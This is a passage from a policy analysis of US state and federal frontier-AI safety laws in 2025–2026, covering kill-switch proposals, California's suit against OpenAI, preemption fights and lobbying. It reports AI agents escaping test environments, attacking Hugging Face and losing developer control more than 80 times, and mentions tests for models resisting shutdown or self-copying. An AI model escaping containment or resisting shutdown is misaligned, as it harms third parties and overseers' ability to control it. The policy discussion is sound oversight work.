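SB 53 kept the disclosure and reporting requirements and dropped most of the others. A developer violates it by failing to publish its framework, departing from that framework, misleading the public about catastrophic risks or failing to report a serious incident. A developer can release a dangerous model without violating SB 53 if its framework allows the release and it describes the risks honestly. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest developers. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

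Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August 2025 asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models or agreed to federal testing. After the bill became law, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards a common approach with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states regulating AI development at all.

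The bill had clearly changed more than the companies' positions. SB 53 omitted SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and large penalties, which resolved most of Meta's and Anthropic's objections. OpenAI's complaint about state laws applied equally to both bills, and OpenAI continued to make it, though more politely.

SB 53 was also easy for the leading developers to accept because they had already promised most of what it required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the law would formalise practices that it and others already followed. The law did add a fine for companies that abandon their published frameworks, whereas they could have quietly dropped a voluntary promise.

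### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed much the same course in a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to SB 53. The new text dropped the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. But it kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and it created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027.

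OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois in spring 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for the worst disasters if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and have outside auditors check them. Both companies already published safety reports, so SB 3444 would have given them legal protection in return for something they were already doing. Anthropic still chose the bill that would have given outsiders more power over it.

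The bill that became law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have.

In 2024 OpenAI wanted federal rules in place of state ones, but by 2026 it was arguing that similar state laws could become the basis for a federal standard. This position suits a company that expects some regulation, because the early states effectively write the first draft, and a developer can influence legislators in Sacramento or Springfield more easily than a divided Congress. It also gave OpenAI a reason to want good state laws. In August 2026 it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

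### Audits and kill switches

Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Both laws regulate the evaluators, but a general requirement for developers to undergo these assessments is still only a proposal in California.

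On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards, including ways to shut down dangerous models. Over the summer, AI agents had repeatedly broken out of their developers' test environments. The order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, pointed out that SB 1047 had been more specific and would have required safeguards before training began (UA.News, *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*).

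Anthropic sent Newsom a letter with its proposals on 15 October, and OpenAI sent one on 20 October, according to the Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI backed two kinds of outside check. An annual audit would establish whether a company had followed its published rules and met its legal duties. Whenever serious risks arose in training, testing or internal use, a separate technical evaluation would examine whether the model was safe and its safeguards worked. OpenAI also asked California to develop common evaluation standards with the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

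OpenAI's letter supported a duty to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat appears. OpenAI preferred the term "emergency shutdown mechanisms" to "kill switch" because no single button can stop every AI system. Depending on the problem, a developer might have to halt training, isolate an agent, cut off its tools and network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted to divide these duties among developers, cloud providers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls. It added that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open model running on someone else's computers.

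Anthropic proposed more outside control. It wanted evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models and internal information, and to be paid from a state-managed fund instead of by the company under review. Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months. These would also cover models used only inside the company if they were much more capable than the public ones. If an independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm, the attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development.

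Anthropic opposed a requirement to build switches that shut down a whole model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. It argued that disabling one agent or cutting off one customer would work better. The companies' proposals overlap, because OpenAI's mechanisms include isolating a single agent and Anthropic's "circuit breakers" could apply to a whole model if necessary. The companies disagree more about who decides. OpenAI would require the developer to act, whereas Anthropic would let a judge overrule the developer. Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved, since the federal government had restricted its models in June by administrative order.

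Another objection is that a mandatory kill switch would be redundant. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and a developer that has released an open model cannot recall every copy, whatever the law requires. This is right about the switch itself, but a developer must also notice a problem before it can respond. California says that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A switch would not have helped during that time, but a requirement to monitor agents and rehearse shutdowns might have.

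The governor's experts published recommendations on 18 November that go further than either company did. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a developer could not or would not contain a dangerous system. A full shutdown would be a last resort, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed, according to the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent specialists would regularly test whether models could resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves elsewhere.

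The experts would also require independent testing and let the state limit the use of AI to design more AI. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, shorter than the deadline in SB 1047. The state would license evaluators and might assign them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning evaluators responds to a problem that Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation non-profit METR, described to the state senate. He said evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want more work. That pressure weakens an annual audit when the company picks and pays the evaluator.

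### California's suit against OpenAI

Two days before those recommendations, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape and missed signs that agents were getting out. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

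Bonta is relying on two general laws, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances. SB 53 fits these facts poorly, although the state can cite breaches of other statutes in an unfair competition case. Its definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. SB 1047 would have let him ask for that directly.

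Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer that OpenAI misled. Either way, a court order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

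OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He cited published technical reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, according to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His complaint about fairness supports a law that binds every developer, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were false. No court has ruled on these issues.

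Both companies told Newsom in October that they supported wider incident reporting, including for agents that exceed their authority. The complaint's most relevant allegation on this point is that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The dispute shows why a reporting rule needs someone who can compel companies to answer, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's support for reporting is insincere, because a company facing a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to hand over as little as possible.

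### Why the companies moved

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved closer to SB 1047. They supported audits, faster or wider incident reporting and some way of stopping dangerous systems, all of which had been in the bill.

The companies may have learned from the incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". About a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Its October proposals also fit what went wrong, since the agents escaped during testing and OpenAI proposed outside evaluations of testing and internal use. A company worried only about appearances could easily have left those out. But Bonta says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If so, it knew of the danger when it opposed SB 1047,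 though seeing hundreds of its own agents attack another company was probably more persuasive than a forecast.

The less flattering explanation is that companies support rules they already meet. This accounts for most of what happened in 2025, when developers accepted laws that turned their existing promises into legal duties. It also fits OpenAI's audit, which would partly test the company against rules it wrote itself. OpenAI wrote its October letter after the governor ordered new proposals and the attorney general opened an investigation. Stricter rules were likely by then, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting a moderate version.

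Anthropic's proposal is harder to explain this way. A court order suspending a leading model could cost the company billions of dollars, and no developer can be sure that a future model will meet an outside evaluator's standard. The safeguards Anthropic asked for, an independent review and then a judge's decision, make such an order unlikely, but the risk is not trivial. OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny than it had in 2024, but it still wanted the developer to decide when to stop.

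Newsom's own bill will test what both companies will accept. He announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted it and that he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. The experts' version of the shutdown power would let officials act before a judge rules, which neither company proposed in October.

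## The fight over federal preemption, and the money spent on it

A company that loses in a state legislature can still hope that Congress will override the result. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have made four main attempts to block state AI laws, two through legislation and two from the White House. None has yet overridden a state law.

### Four attempts in a year

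In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate can pass that kind of bill with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes. OpenAI had already proposed working with the federal government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). In May, Altman told senators that following 50 different sets of rules would slow his company down. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

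Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that it was too blunt for a technology that changes so fast. The company more than doubled its lobbying spending that quarter, to $910,000, and its lobbying covered the budget bill's AI provisions, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

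Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since supporters of the moratorium such as Senator Ted Cruz also voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. The moratorium would probably have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing the safety laws for frontier developers that they enacted after the vote.

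Republican lawmakers tried again in November to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to attach the provision to the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress was almost certain to pass. Trump supported the idea and called for a single federal standard. Republican leaders left the provision out in December, after members of both parties objected.

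Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Besides creating the Justice Department task force, the order threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Those states stood to lose the part of their share of a $42.5 billion internet-access programme that does not pay for building networks. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

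The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. He said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", Broadband Breakfast reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

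The administration has done better by pressuring individual states. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

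Colorado weakened its AI law while facing two lawsuits, which may be another success for the administration, though the legislature had already postponed the law once before Trump signed the order. Connecticut, Illinois and New York went ahead with new laws after the order. CCIA unsuccessfully asked Connecticut's governor for a veto.

### Republican critics and patient Democrats

Republicans have never been united behind preemption. Semafor reported in June 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and other populists in the party are reluctant to give AI companies anything that looks like a win. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has called for stricter rules on AI. Two Republicans were among the attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia who objected when the Federal Communications Commission considered preempting state AI laws. Some of this opposition is about technology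 companies and some is about states' rights, so a bill that satisfied one group of critics might not satisfy the other.

Altman spent a day on Capitol Hill in early June promoting what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on existing state laws. Semafor reported that a broad group of Democrats wanted to wait until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit for a law. Asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied "It's June", apparently meaning that too little time was left.

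Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, thought waiting was dangerous because it would let a few powerful companies set the rules. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with binding duties for the largest developers. This put Trahan at odds with Democratic leaders, who were writing their own AI agenda for the election.

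Companies disagreed too. In September, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

### The arguments, and the evidence on cost

Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws are expensive to follow and sometimes contradict each other. Schruers points to online safety, where a law may require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. According to Keith, Schruers argues that small companies suffer most, because some will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

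Good evidence on the size of these costs is scarce. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is of very little use for judging what companies spend to comply with state laws.

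Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Companies have to comply only with bills that become law, and many of the 131 will not apply to any given company.

The cost argument is fairly weak for the frontier safety laws in California and New York, because the two laws are very similar and place most of their duties on the largest developers. Where their incident-reporting deadlines differ, a developer can usually satisfy both states by meeting the shorter one. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring, chatbots or consumer systems, which can apply to a small company that only uses someone else's model.

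Supporters also say that a patchwork of laws would weaken the United States in competition with other countries, above all China. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument in general terms in May 2026. But a strict federal law would also slow American developers, so the argument supports light rules more than it supports national ones.

Opponents reply that preemption would remove the only binding rules before Congress had written others. That was true of the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in place of the state laws, but is less true of the 2026 bills, which would put federal duties on developers. Fiefia objects to the freeze in the House draft because new risks might appear while states could not respond. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He and 202 other state lawmakers also warned Congress in June that technology companies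 would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, says preemption gets harder as states pass more laws, so its supporters want Congress to act early, while its opponents have an incentive to delay.

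### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. In 2025, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That total covers every AI issue, including chips and copyright, and nobody has to report how much of it was spent on preemption.

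The older technology companies still spend the most. The table uses two sets of figures from federal disclosures, one from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and one from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million |
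| Google (Alphabet) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | About $3 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing faster. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. In the next quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure is not exactly comparable. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

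These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic spent about 0.01% of its third-quarter revenue on lobbying, so the amount is weak evidence of how strongly it holds its views. The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on, such as AI safety standards for Anthropic and frameworks for safety oversight for OpenAI, but not which rules it wanted.

### The super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026.

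Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. The couple's donations were personal, not from OpenAI.

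The full list of donors is harder to establish. The network includes a nonprofit that can run ads without naming its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First, which supports stricter regulation, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, including $20 million that Reuters reported in July 2026. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Even so, money for the nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

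| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published in the days after the election. Stan cites a lower figure of $79 million from AI super PACs, but the tracker it comes from covered only House and Senate races.

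Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June and lost. Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and does not oppose regulation.

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew after OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

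Both networks then largely avoided competitive races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, on Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

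The winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's original AI Act. Both will enter the House in January.

Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on the states. It allocated $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Spending on state races makes sense for a company that doubts Congress will preempt state laws soon, because governors and state legislators can stop or weaken those laws.

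### What the money shows

A group's choice of targets is better evidence of its motives than the amount it spends. Leading the Future spent more opposing the co-author of a state AI safety law than it spent on any other race, which fits its stated aim of stopping such laws. Its support for dozens of incumbents in safe seats, many with little record on AI, looks more like an attempt to buy access.

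Donors' overall giving is much harder to interpret, because they have interests besides AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Both men also invest in cryptocurrency and have views on tax. Musk put in more than $445 million, and his interests go well beyond xAI.

Anthropic's gifts are consistent with both a sincere belief in stricter rules and an attempt to raise its rivals' costs. Twenty million dollars was about 0.1% of its revenue in one quarter, so the amount alone doesn't show which motive matters more. Anthropic probably took more political risk than financial risk, because it was funding opponents of the administration's policy on state laws.

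Win rates are nearly useless as evidence of a super PAC's influence, because backing favourites raises them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Many of Leading the Future's 41 winning candidates would also have won without its help.

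Its defeats are also weak evidence, because Republicans lost competitive races across the country in 2026 for many reasons. In the Bores race, the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, but nobody knows how Bores would have done without spending by either side.

Evidence that the money changed lawmakers' positions is just as weak. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations. One of its main beneficiaries in the House, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, wants "federal guardrails". But a super PAC may have its greatest effect on legislators it never attacks, if they avoid AI bills for fear of becoming the next target, and spending records would not show that effect. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress now fear voters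 on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 60-vote threshold helps the industry block a federal safety law. But preemption needs 60 votes too, unless it can go into a budget bill, and if the Senate does nothing, the state laws stay in force.

### Since the election

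By early December, Congress had passed no preemption law in the session after the election. Republicans had tried to use the year-end defence act for preemption in 2025, but lawmakers are now using it for restrictions on chip exports instead.

The main development has been in the House, where Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set minimum standards that states can exceed, rather than a limit on what states can require. The bill is the successor to her June draft with Obernolte. He has not agreed to the change, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

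At a panel on 1 December, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a consistent national approach. A federal floor would not guarantee one, because states could still add stricter rules. They may well do so, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Trump has little reason to sign a bill that leaves the stricter state laws in place.

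## Two federal bills: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The leading House bill and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would both put binding federal duties on frontier developers and override some state laws. They differ most over who could stop a dangerous model. The House bill would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and Anthropic's draft would give it to a federal judge.

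### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

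| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 269 pages, including jobs, cybersecurity and research | 74 pages, on frontier models only |
| Who needs a licensed evaluator | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Regulator | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
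| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those that put new duties on developers in three areas |
| Expiry | Main duties and preemption end after three years | None |

Both texts cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the July bill, every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it at release and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are following it. Only the largest developers would need a licensed evaluator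 to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The new thresholds help medium-sized developers. A company that earned $600 million and spent $1 billion on AI each year would have needed a licensed evaluator under the June draft. Over three years it would earn $1.8 billion and spend $3 billion, well short of the July threshold, so it would need only the annual audit. Officials could raise the thresholds later but not lower them. This restriction should reassure start-ups, but it will become a weakness if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

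California's SB 53 largely lets a developer decide what its own safety plan requires. The FRONTIER Act would leave less room for a weak plan, because it would require the under secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days. The largest developers' evaluators would then report at least every six months on whether each developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

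The bill defines this phrase as a cost-benefit test. A developer passes if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, the test is lenient. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion. A popular model might well bring more than that in benefits, but most people would still not want a company to take that chance on their behalf.

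A developer that received a bad report would have 14 days to tell the evaluator how it planned to respond. The evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The developer would have to publish the report, with some redactions, but the bill contains no fine for rejecting an evaluator's advice. Commerce could require some corrections through its own rules.

Developers would still choose and hire their evaluators. To keep evaluators honest, the bill would require Commerce to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had warned the developer and been ignored. Licensed evaluators could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so they would have much more reason to fear losing their licences than being sued.

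The incident-reporting rules are stronger than those in California's SB 53 because they cover any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. They would therefore have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. But the 72-hour reporting deadline would start only once the developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened, and OpenAI says it learned of that attack from Hugging Face.

A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

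Neither House text would do much about military AI. Both exclude the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The July bill would also let a developer delay its public report on a model it had supplied under national security secrecy, as long as it sent the report to the under secretary.

### The Secretary's emergency power

Under the June draft, if an evaluator found that a developer's breach of the rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have referred it to the Attorney General, who could have gone to court. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act first, by suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

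The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. The company would have ten days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, which would then have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. Courts could not intervene until the Secretary issued a final order, except to hear a claim that the power itself was unconstitutional.

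A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it. The company could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge decided otherwise.

Disobeying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine alone might not persuade a company of that size to switch off its best model. The bill also sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order, and executives would probably take that more seriously.

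The emergency section would also restrain the government, by becoming the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export restrictions that took Anthropic's models offline in June. However, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which collects the sponsors' reasons for the bill, does not mention them. The clause might not prevent a repeat, since officials could give a different reason for their next restriction.

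### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, this included California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. The July bill is narrower, and that requirement would probably survive. The bill bans "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new", so it is unclear whether California could keep enforcing the parts of SB 53 that were already in force.

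States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on two such laws, so it could probably continue. States could also keep protecting children and regulating how people use AI.

The difference in scope between the two texts is therefore partly offset by a difference in duration. The July bill would override fewer state laws, but both the override and the federal duties would be permanent. Under the June draft, both would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

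### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic published its own proposals on 10 June, six days after the House draft. Its Advanced AI Framework would require frontier developers to test their models, submit to independent evaluation and publish regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei argued that President Trump's recent executive order, which set up voluntary testing, did not go far enough. He wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He said even stricter rules might become necessary.

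Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). The framework also promised to oppose preemption of state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, a promise critics later used against the company. Anthropic also demanded a "rigorous" law, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald.

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft borrows wording from SB 53. It sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but gives officials much less power to act on them.

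| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for stopping a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can stop it | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the government's request |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| Who licenses evaluators | The Commerce Department, for the largest developers | Nobody |
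| Power to make further rules | Broad, including minimum requirements for safety plans | Almost none |
| State rules overridden | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Rules on the same subjects, and apparently state orders suspending a model |

In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, described the draft's test for stopping a model. The head of the responsible agency would have to explain in detail why nothing short of the restriction would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not defer to the agency's view and would have to consider how the restriction would harm the developer. Calvin objected that the draft did not direct the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

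### One dangerous model under each bill

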